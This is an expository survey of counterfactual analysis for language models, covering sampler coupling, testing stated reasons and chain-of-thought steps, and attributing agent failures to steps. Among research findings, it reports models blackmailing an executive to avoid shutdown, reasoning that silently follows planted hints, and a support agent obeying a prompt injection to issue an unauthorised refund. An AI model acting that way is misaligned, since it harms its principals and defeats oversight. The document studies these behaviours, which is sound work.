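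In one example, Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everyone she loves. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the sampling noise, the story stayed the same for several sentences, but then Maeve was reunited with her lost love. With fresh noise, the story diverged after only a few words. Even with shared noise, one different token changes the probabilities of all later ones, so small differences can grow.

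A common alternative sampler is not stable. It lists the tokens in a fixed order, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose share of that range contains the number. Suppose tokens C, A and B, in that order, have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the number is 0.68. The sampler picks A, whose share runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If a new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36, A's share ends at 0.64, so the sampler picks B for the same number, even though A's probability grew by a larger factor than B's. If A came first in the list, the new prompt could not switch the choice from A to B for any number drawn.

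Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise with a uniqueness result. If each token's score is its log probability plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But this result assumes that the sampler works this way, and they acknowledge that other stable samplers exist.

### Running the new prompt

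Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this is necessary. If the model is treated as truly random, the counterfactual answer is simply what it produces when given the new prompt:

P(answer would have been y\* under prompt x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

Anyone who can query the model can estimate this by running the new prompt many times.

The formula follows from a general theory that Beckers (2024) developed in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In that theory, an actual outcome shows only how a mechanism behaved with the inputs it had. Every token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changes every token's inputs, so the original answer provides no information about the new one. Galhotra and Halpern assume the same kind of independence for causal Bayesian networks.

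Beckers also considers a literal reading, in which the random number generator is part of the model. Computers generate "random" numbers with deterministic programs that start from a seed, such as the time of day. With the generator included, each new prompt has exactly one counterfactual answer. But that answer could depend on whether the run happened on Tuesday or Wednesday, so Beckers rejects this reading as too sensitive to irrelevant details. It is also impractical, because users rarely know the generator's state.

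He places Gumbel-max somewhere between the two readings because it models the sampler's noise but assumes that someone can replace the sampler without changing the model. Many models don't need a replacement. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, already uses Gumbel-max.

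Beckers's stronger objection is that Gumbel-max does more than guarantee stability. In one example, three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. A change makes the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability excludes neither remaining outcome, yet Gumbel-max gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. He proposes imposing stability directly, by removing the outcomes it excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

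This can distort how often a token appears, which he doesn't mention. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 under the old prompt and 0.7 under the new one, and B is the only alternative. If the original run produced A, the rule excludes B, so the counterfactual is always A. If the original run produced B, the rule excludes nothing, so the counterfactual is A with probability 0.7. Averaged over original runs, A appears in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of counterfactuals, although the new prompt produces it only 70% of the time. With Gumbel-max, this average always equals the token's probability under the new prompt.

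Re-running preserves the average too, but it can make a trivial change look important. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and adding a space to the prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Re-running gives a 99.9% chance that the number would have been different with the space, while Gumbel-max gives a chance of zero.

### One example, three answers

In a single run with the same two tokens, the original prompt gave A a probability of 0.6, and the model picked A. The changed prompt gives A a probability of 0.7. How likely is it that the model would have picked B in that run if it had been given the changed prompt?

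Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and a new prompt changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. If the model picked A under the original prompt, Gumbel-max gives a probability of 0 that it would have picked B under the new one. Gumbel-max adds random noise, g_A and g_B, to the log-probabilities of A and B and picks the larger total. Since the model picked A, g_B − g_A was less than log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the same noise, the model picks A under the new prompt whenever this difference is less than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so it would certainly pick A again. Re-running the model with the new prompt ignores the original draw and gives B a probability of 0.3.

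The user chose the prompt independently of the noise, so exogeneity holds and Tian and Pearl's bounds apply. The original prompt gives A in 60% of runs, and the new prompt gives B in 30%. All the runs that give B with the new prompt could be among those that give A with the original, so the probability that a run that gave A would have given B with the new prompt is between 0 and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A sampler would reach the upper limit if it used the same random number for both prompts but listed A first for the original and B first for the new one.

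The table adds a second case, in which the new prompt lowers A's probability to 0.45.

| Coupling | A rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | A falls from 0.6 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.25 |
| Re-running | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Bounds without a chosen coupling | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.92 |

With two tokens, Gumbel-max always gives the lower bound, because stability is then equivalent to monotonicity. The interval can be useless, as when A's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and the bounds run from 0 to 1.

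We can't determine which coupling to use by querying the model. More runs would give more precise estimates of 0.6 and 0.7, but every coupling in the table is consistent with both. With access to the sampler's code, we could work out what that sampler would have done with the same noise, but whether the noise should stay the same depends on why we are asking the question.

### Which coupling suits which task

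Reusing the noise helps when someone wants to change one detail of a text and keep most of the rest. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) does this to show students an improved version of their own writing. The method recovers noise from the student's text, has a model generate a version with a different score on one criterion, and multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor that controls similarity. On a set of student essays, its texts scored 0.48 for similarity to the original, against at most 0.33 for three other methods, and also matched the requested scores better. On a set of summaries, a competing method produced texts closer to the originals, but they rarely achieved the requested score. Unless the factor is 1, the noise no longer reproduces the model's own probabilities, so the method is a writing aid rather than a way to estimate counterfactuals.

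A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference to the answer. Beckers argues that stability makes such changes unnecessarily hard to find, because it favours the original answer. He suggests considering only new answers that differ greatly from the original, relative to the change in the prompt, and that are at least as likely under the new prompt as the original answer was under the old one. He leaves the implementation to future work. To avoid mistaking chance for an effect, one should run both prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears. If A means "approve", the change raises the approval rate from 60% to 70%, whatever the coupling. For a claim about one past decision, the probability should be given as the interval from 0 to 0.5 unless there is a reason to prefer a particular coupling.

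**Comparing models with fewer samples.** Corvelo Benz and colleagues give two models the same noise, which removes the variation that comes from separate random draws. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the other 70%. The expected difference is 0.1 with or without shared noise. With independent noise, the variance of the difference is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. With shared Gumbel noise, the better model is right whenever the other is, so the variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, and the same precision takes one fifth as many samples. On real benchmarks, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% for similar models, but by almost nothing for very different ones.

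When models are ranked by how often each beats the others, sharing noise between them can change the ranking. In an example with three models and two prompts, one model ranked last with independent noise and first with shared noise. This happened because shared noise produces more ties, and the ranking counts wins without subtracting losses. Wins minus losses is the safer measure because it would give the same ranking either way in this example.

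### Actions instead of tokens

When an agent uses a language model to choose actions, a counterfactual that keeps the same token may preserve the wrong thing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 means facing the animal. Reusing the token noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though hiding was cautious and facing the lion is reckless.

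Their method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as cautious or courageous, and works in three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, here "cautious".
2. Use that noise to find how likely each meaning would be in the new situation.
3. Choose among the new actions according to how well they fit those meanings.

The method needs only sampled outputs, but it may need many. One test altered GPT-2 XL to write about women instead of men and compared 250 biographies with their counterfactuals. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with professions held stable, and in 40% with token noise reused. This confirms that the method preserves what the user chooses to hold fixed, but not that profession was the right choice.

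An agent's surroundings can be random too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile network from written instructions. To estimate what different instructions would have done, the method reuses the language model's noise and infers the network conditions from the original run. Its average error for data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the system again. The test favours the method, because the paper defines the true counterfactual as a rerun with the same random seed. But holding conditions fixed makes sense here, since radio interference and user traffic are part of the particular situation in question. Replaying an agent's whole run raises the same problem at every step.

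### Hosted models at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should make the choice of coupling irrelevant, but the outputs of models that companies run on their own servers often still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. One reason, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), is that graphics processors run many calculations at the same time.

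Some models don't let users control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. In its test, sending the same prompt twice produced two correct answers, but the reasoning differed in wording and by about 13% in length. In September 2026, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried hosted models from several companies and had to record their default sampling settings as unknown.

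Saving the sampler's noise does not fully solve this, because the model's probabilities can also vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, which includes the 0.6 and 0.7 of the two-token example. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests making runs repeatable by running an open model locally while controlling these sources of variation, or by storing and reusing responses. Stored responses make an experiment repeatable, but each is still a single draw. With a hosted model, an investigator should therefore repeat the original prompt as often as the changed one, and count a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the variation between identical runs.

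## Testing a language model's stated reasons and reasoning steps

A bank that uses a language model to match clients with financial advisers can ask it which facts about a client mattered most, and the model might answer "age, income and financial goals". This answer is also generated text, and it can sound reasonable even if a different age would never have changed the recommendation. The bank can check the answer by changing the facts and running the model again.

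### Checking the factors a model cites

Urja Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY describe such a check in *Necessary or Sufficient?*:

1. Give the model a fixed list of factor names. Ask for a decision and the three most influential factors, in order.
2. Record the decision.
3. Alter one factor, leave everything else as it was, and rerun the model. The factor's necessity score is the share of runs in which the decision changes.
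4. Keep that factor and remove or mask the others. Its sufficiency score is the share of runs that return the original decision.
5. Repeat each run, and score the uncited factors in the same way.
6. Compare the scores with the order in which the model cited the factors, and look for uncited factors that score higher than cited ones.

Giving the factors fixed names makes the models' answers comparable. When models could describe the factors in their own words, 93% of the entries in their lists for the adviser task changed if they received the same case again, compared with 24% when the names were fixed. The sufficiency score, measured by keeping one factor and removing the rest, is not Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS).

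The researchers tested eight models on two tasks with 100 invented cases each. They counted GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four models, and the others were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one task, the model chose among 13 advisers for a client described by 18 facts. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt (text meant to bypass a model's safety rules). The researchers ran every altered input three times at temperature zero.

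| Average over the eight models | Choosing an adviser | Rating prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of cited order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of cited order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor has higher necessity than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor has higher sufficiency than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

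A correlation of 1 means the cited order matches the scores perfectly, and a random order would average 0. With only three factors, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the adviser results are poor.

The instructions may be part of the problem, because the models had to consider both whether a different value of a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it, but give only one ranking. The two scores often rank the same factors differently, and then no single ranking can match both.

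The 57.6% figure is not as bad as it looks. If all scores differed, a model that cited three of the 18 client facts at random would have only a 1 in 816 chance of picking the top three. Each score also rests on only three runs, so the highest of the 15 uncited scores is partly luck. Still, the highest-scoring uncited fact had an average necessity of 0.698, close to 0.731 for the fact cited first and well above 0.482 for the one cited third. Someone who monitored only the cited facts would often miss one that the decision depended on.

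In the risk task, the models cited jailbreak attempts most often when these were present, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more. The models may have named the risk that seemed most serious rather than the one that affected the rating most.

### How the replacement changes the score

A necessity score also depends on what replaces the original value. In a separate test on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced the risky passage the model had cited first. The rating changed in 70.6% of runs when the replacement came from a contrasting category, and in 31.1% when it was a differently worded passage from the same category, such as one jailbreak attempt in place of another.

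With same-category replacements, the factors cited second and third scored 0.331 and 0.307, almost the same as the first. These scores probably reflect sensitivity to wording, since even a one-point change in the rating counts as a different decision. A necessity score of 0.3 in this task is therefore weak evidence that the type of risk mattered. It helps to report a same-category replacement next to the contrasting one.

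### Reasoning effort and invented cases

GPT-5.4 chose its three factors better when it reasoned more. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency than a cited one fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, that share fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily. In the adviser task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

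The invented cases are easier to test than real ones. Each risk has its own passage, so the researchers can delete it without changing the rest, whereas a real prompt may spread one threat over several sentences. Income and wealth also tend to go together among real clients, so moving one to the opposite end of its scale can describe a very rare kind of client. The percentages may not carry over to real clients, but a bank could run the same procedure on its own cases. The researchers cannot release the exact records because these follow the bank's proprietary formats and contain potentially harmful prompts.

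### An early test with hypothetical questions

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) used PN and PS to judge such reasoning in GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since superseded. They asked the models whether each number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 6, then asked again supposing that its divisibility by 3 were reversed.

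For divisibility by 6, divisibility by 3 has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.5, because half of the numbers not divisible by 3 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. On two harder problems, no model's answers matched both true values.

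Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a probability. Only 66 of the 400 numbers, or 16.5%, are divisible by 6. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 20% of the questions that ask it to assume a number is not divisible by 3, the formula for PN under monotonicity gives (0.165 − 0.20) / 0.165 = −0.21. A negative value is a useful sign that the factual and hypothetical answers are inconsistent.

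González and Nori measured whether a model answers hypothetical questions correctly. Testing whether a reasoning step influenced the model's answer requires changing that step.

### PNS for a reasoning step

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the PNS of a step as the probability that the original chain gives the correct answer and a chain with that step replaced does not. After the replacement, a model regenerates the rest of the chain, so later steps can differ from the originals too.

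They make two assumptions. Exogeneity means that each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps. This is nearly true by construction, since a language model computes each token from the text so far. Monotonicity means that replacing a step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong final answer into a right one. Under both assumptions,

PNS = P(correct with the original chain) − P(correct with the altered chain)

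If the original chain always leads to the correct answer, the first term is 1 and monotonicity is no longer needed. Tian and Pearl's bounds confirm this, because both ends of the interval then equal 1 − P(correct with the altered chain). The method relies on this case:

1. Check that the full chain gives the correct answer.
2. Replace one step and let a model continue from there several times, avoiding the content of the original step and those that followed from it.
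3. Have a model judge whether each continuation is valid. The estimated PNS is 1 minus the average verdict.
4. Keep the step if its PNS exceeds a threshold, otherwise delete it, and move on to the next.

The estimated PNS can be positive for steps that have no effect. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 60% of attempts, and one successful chain begins with "Let me read this carefully". If the model continues from a replacement sentence, it still succeeds 60% of the time, so the original sentence gets a PNS of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This calculation compares a finished chain, whose answer is fixed, with a fresh attempt at the problem. A fairer comparison would also regenerate the text after the original sentence. Both success rates would then be 60%, so the PNS would be 0 under monotonicity and could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 without it.

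On grade-school maths problems, one version of the pruning method cut the average reasoning chain from 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. But the method uses the correct answer, which isn't known for a new problem.

Training on pruned chains is a better test. Yu and colleagues trained three small models on 1,229 of them. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, one model went from 77 steps per answer to 33, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training it on the unpruned chains raised accuracy further, to 81.6%, with 55 steps per answer. For the other two models, the pruned chains led to shorter answers and higher accuracy than the unpruned ones. Yu and colleagues did not train these models on chains shortened by another method, so the benefit may come from brevity rather than from the causal criterion.

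A higher average PNS after pruning is weaker evidence, because removing the lowest scores raises almost any average. This also applies to the increase from 0.41 to 0.88 that *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports on ten questions.

### When a model corrects its own errors

Monotonicity is doubtful for models that check their work. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, at four bits for each of the five digits, overlooking a leading zero. It then converted the number to decimal, got 19 binary digits from that, noticed the discrepancy and found its mistake.

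Suppose the model accepts 20 in one run. If someone replaced that plausible error with an absurd one, such as 500 bits, the model might recheck the calculation and get the correct answer, 19. Monotonicity rules out cases like this, where a worse step corrects the answer.

As in the drug example, the data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If an incorrect step raises the success rate, monotonicity is false. Reporting PNS as an interval is safer for models that often correct themselves.

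### Resampling from each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues avoid the unfair comparison with a finished chain. For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same as the original. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

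Σ_a p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is its probability with the sentence. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

They applied this to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which averaged 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations. In the binary example, the chance of success jumped at the sentence that began the conversion to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer, missed this jump because the model had not yet done the conversion at that point.

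Like a drug trial, the measure compares averages, so it misses opposite effects that cancel out. A sentence that causes as many runs to succeed as to fail gets a score of 0.

The model may also bring back a deleted idea later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. One response is to remove several steps together. *ICE* (2026) proposes deleting steps or keeping only some of them, and comparing the results with those for randomly selected steps.

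Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, instead keep resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the chain. They examined chains from four models that ended in blackmail, in a scenario where the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four resamplings, and removing them completely barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The stated motive therefore seems mostly a rationalisation, although Macar and colleagues caution that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model.

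The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had little effect, while sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A test that inserts text from another source, as one version of Yu and colleagues' method does, may therefore underestimate a step's influence.

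Some influences on a model's answer never appear in its written reasoning. In another experiment, researchers added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question and selected chains of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the beginning of one of these chains. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Scoring sentences one by one could therefore rate each as unimportant even though together they largely decide the answer.

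An investigator with access to a model's parameters can change them instead of editing the text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) alters selected parameters and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes.

### Benchmarks with known counterfactuals

The prompts in the adviser test had separate fields that the researchers could edit. In ordinary text, a concept such as work experience may affect many sentences, which makes it harder to tell what the text would have been without it. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, uses restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one of four concepts. It treats the difference between a model's outputs for the two versions as the true effect and tests how well explanation methods predict it. Many popular methods did no better than a simple baseline that compares reviews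 with different concept values.

A human rewrite is only a guess at the counterfactual text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead generates texts from a known structural causal model. The model's equations determine the values of concepts such as a job applicant's gender, education and experience. GPT-4o then turns these values into a text of about 300 words, using a random writer profile and a template. To create the counterfactual, *LIBERTy* changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it while holding the background factors fixed, and has GPT-4o write a new text with the same profile and template.

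The three datasets cover job applications, diseases and violence against nurses, and each has about 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts. The table shows averages over five models. An error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a similar text, judged by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
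| Match with a text that has similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match with a similar text, judged by a general language tool | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model write the counterfactual | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal state (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods look for an existing text that has the new concept value but is otherwise similar to the original, and compare the model's outputs for the two texts.

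Counterfactuals written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal on LIBERTy by noting that people and language models edit text in similar ways, so CEBaB favored methods that imitate human editing. The benchmarks also test different kinds of change. An editor who changes an applicant's gender may leave the education section alone, which is close to a direct change. LIBERTy's equations make a flow-through change, which can alter education too. A poor score on LIBERTy therefore doesn't show that a language model's edits are useless for testing a direct change.

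LIBERTy treats its counterfactuals as exact because GPT-4o runs at temperature zero. Hosted models can produce different outputs even at that setting, so some of the measured effects may include differences in wording unrelated to the concept.

Researchers can use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly a model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responds unusually weakly to demographic concepts, and suggest that its developers trained it to do so. In the job applications, changing race shifted its output by 0.417, while the effect in the underlying equations was 0.636. But in the data on violence against nurses, GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of the five models, at 0.724 against a true effect of 0.484. A model that responds weakly to race on one task may therefore respond strongly to it on another.

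## Tracing an agent's failure to a step

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a database or a code editor and reading what they return. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the harm, but the agent had made the wrong decision one step earlier.

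Resampling a sentence in a reasoning text affects only the text that follows. An agent's step can also change a file or a customer's account, so testing the step also requires restoring the agent's environment.

### Why the record is not enough

Developers usually diagnose a failure by reading the record of the finished run, or by having another model read it. Suppose a coding agent misreads a file at step 8, skips a test at step 30 and fails. The run may have been bound to fail after the misreading, in which case skipping the test made no difference. Or the agent may usually notice such a misreading when it runs the test. The record is the same in both cases, because it contains only what happened after the agent skipped the test.

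Successful runs contain mistakes too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) mixed ten successful runs with failed ones and asked several models to mark the first mistake in each. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

### Restoring a step and running forward

An experiment can supply the missing continuations:

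1. Restore the agent and its environment to their state just before a step, and check that the restored state is correct.
2. Change only that step, or only what the agent sees at that point.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat with fresh randomness and record the success rate.
5. Do the same from the same state without the change, and subtract that success rate.

If the later randomness is independent of the original run, as in Beckers's approach, the success rate in step 4 estimates the probability of necessity (PN) of the original action compared with its replacement. Detecting small differences takes many runs, since with 20 runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 16 percentage points.

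Step 5 is necessary because agents often succeed on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where they could restore every state exactly. They took 62 failed runs, repeated the agent's own action at a random step and let the agent continue. It succeeded 27.7% of the time. They then asked 13 models to pick one step in each run and replace its action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. In one run, another model's replacement action failed in all five attempts, while the original action succeeded in three of five.

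A correction can work even if it isn't made at the step where the problem began. Canale and Soulis point out that if an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could rescue the run.

### Editing the record or undoing the event

Suppose a coding agent writes a faulty fix to a file at step 10, and only 10% of continuations from there succeed. An investigator could delete the fix from the record the agent sees but leave the file unchanged. If 25% of continuations then succeed, seeing the fix in the record lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. This is a direct effect, because only what the agent sees has changed. The investigator could also restore the state before step 10 and prevent the fix. If 80% of those continuations succeed, the total effect of the fix is 70 points, which includes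 the effect of the damage to the file.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) draw this distinction and warn that the first experiment can create a situation that no real run would produce. Here, the agent would find a change in the file that its record doesn't mention. A similar problem arises when direct changes to a loan application produce an impossible applicant.

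Editing the record is enough if the event changed nothing else. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that keeps the executed steps fixed and edits only the text the model sees at one decision, to check whether missing or buried information caused a failure. Such edits can have large effects. In one experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models played 80 rounds of a game in which players can cooperate or not. Replacing 78 rounds of the record with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

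An agent's earlier changes to its environment can also affect whether it succeeds later. In another cited study, coding agents worked on several bugs in a row. They solved 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correctly repaired code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's program offers five interventions on a step: resample the agent's action, replace it, replace the tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. For each step, its main method keeps the earlier actions fixed, resamples the action from the same model, and runs the agent forward several times. It reports the resulting shift in the distribution of outcomes as the step's effect, with a confidence interval.

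Redrawing one action also means redrawing all later ones. An irrelevant greeting at step 1 can seem important because each rerun also redraws the real decision at step 2. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, called the point of commitment. In the refund example, this is the decision to refund.

This rule can place the blame too late. Suppose an agent makes a fatal decision at step 10 but has a 5% chance of noticing it at step 40. Step 40 then has a small effect, which a few reruns would not detect. With enough reruns, the interval for that effect would exclude zero, and the blame would move to step 40.

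The rule also selects only one step when two are jointly responsible. Shah tested a synthetic model in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The reported totals imply that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when its action is drawn again. Starting from a run where both went wrong, the probability of failure is 1 if both actions stay fixed, 0.3 if one does and 0.09 if neither does. Drawing the first action again also redraws the second, so the first step's effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Drawing the second again leaves the first fixed, so the second step's effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The effects add up to 1.61, more than the total of 0.91 to be explained, and the rule selects only the second step.

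Shapley values divide the 0.91 fairly. Each step's share is its average contribution over both orders of fixing the actions:

½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence. In another synthetic model, it correctly found the one decisive step. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but they don't measure how well the method works on real agents. The demonstrations use imitation tools, and the program isn't designed to handle real tools with side effects.

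### CausalFlow

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for K corrected versions of each step in a failed run. A step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the run into a success, and 0 otherwise.

This score rises with the number of attempts. If each replacement rescues the run with probability 0.1, the chance of a score of 1 is 1 − 0.9^K, which is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. If the agent would recover 10% of the time without any correction, replacements that have no effect would produce the same scores. In a 20-step run with that recovery rate at every step, three attempts per step would flag about five steps. Subtracting the control's success rate from the share of successful replacements would give an effect of 0 on average.

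The paper's data suggest that this is a real problem. In a test with five corrections per step on 100 failed runs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 615 steps, or about six per run, had at least two successful corrections. That average is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps.

Bonagiri and colleagues used three corrections per step in their main experiments and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on four benchmarks. They executed the corrected runs only on the coding benchmark and used a language model to predict the outcome on the others. The prompt that requested corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer cut the success rate per correction from 63% to 41% on difficult web-search questions, but made almost no difference on maths problems.

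The reported precision for the flagged steps is 0.68 to 0.84, but a flagged step counts as correct if some replacement makes the run succeed, which is the same criterion that flagged it. The experiments are therefore evidence that changing one step can often make a failed run succeed, but not that the flagged steps caused the failures.

### Measuring the chance of success along a run

Shen and colleagues measured how an agent's chance of success changed during 47 failed coding runs. They rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands, and discarded a run if any output or file differed from the original. About a quarter of the runs failed this check. They then started eight continuations at regular intervals and added more where the success rate fell, for an average of 331 continuations per run.

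In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the chance declined more gradually. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through the run, often while the agent was still reading code. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and the agent's success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

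Even this many runs can rarely identify a single step reliably. When the researchers simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. The point of no return is a more reliable measure. They define it as the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested.

The curves also show when to give up on a run and start again. Restarting when a new attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would have raised expected success from 44% to 57%, assuming that this never interrupted a run that would have succeeded. Restarting at the step a model had marked as the first mistake would have lowered expected success.

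### Restored copies that agree with one another

These experiments depend on restoring saved states accurately. A common check compares hashes, which are short values computed from the saved data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether states with identical hashes also behave identically. They used an environment in which tool calls fail at random, and a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored them and compared how the runs continued.

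| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copy differs from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies differ from one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy differs from the live run after the random stream's position is restored too | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The tool failures came from a random stream, a sequence of numbers determined by a starting seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the saved state did not record how much, so every copy started again from the beginning. The copies had the same tool failures as each other but not as the live run, so comparing copies could not reveal the error. Repeated continuations may also not be independent, because they can all encounter the same tool failures.

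Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a "replay certificate" with their results. To obtain one, researchers continue from the restored state without edits and measure how often the result matches a separate reference run, which can be the live run or one rebuilt by executing the recorded steps again. A claim about what would have happened in a particular run requires an exact match under the same randomness. A claim about success rates requires only that restored and live runs have similar distributions of outcomes, within a margin chosen in advance.

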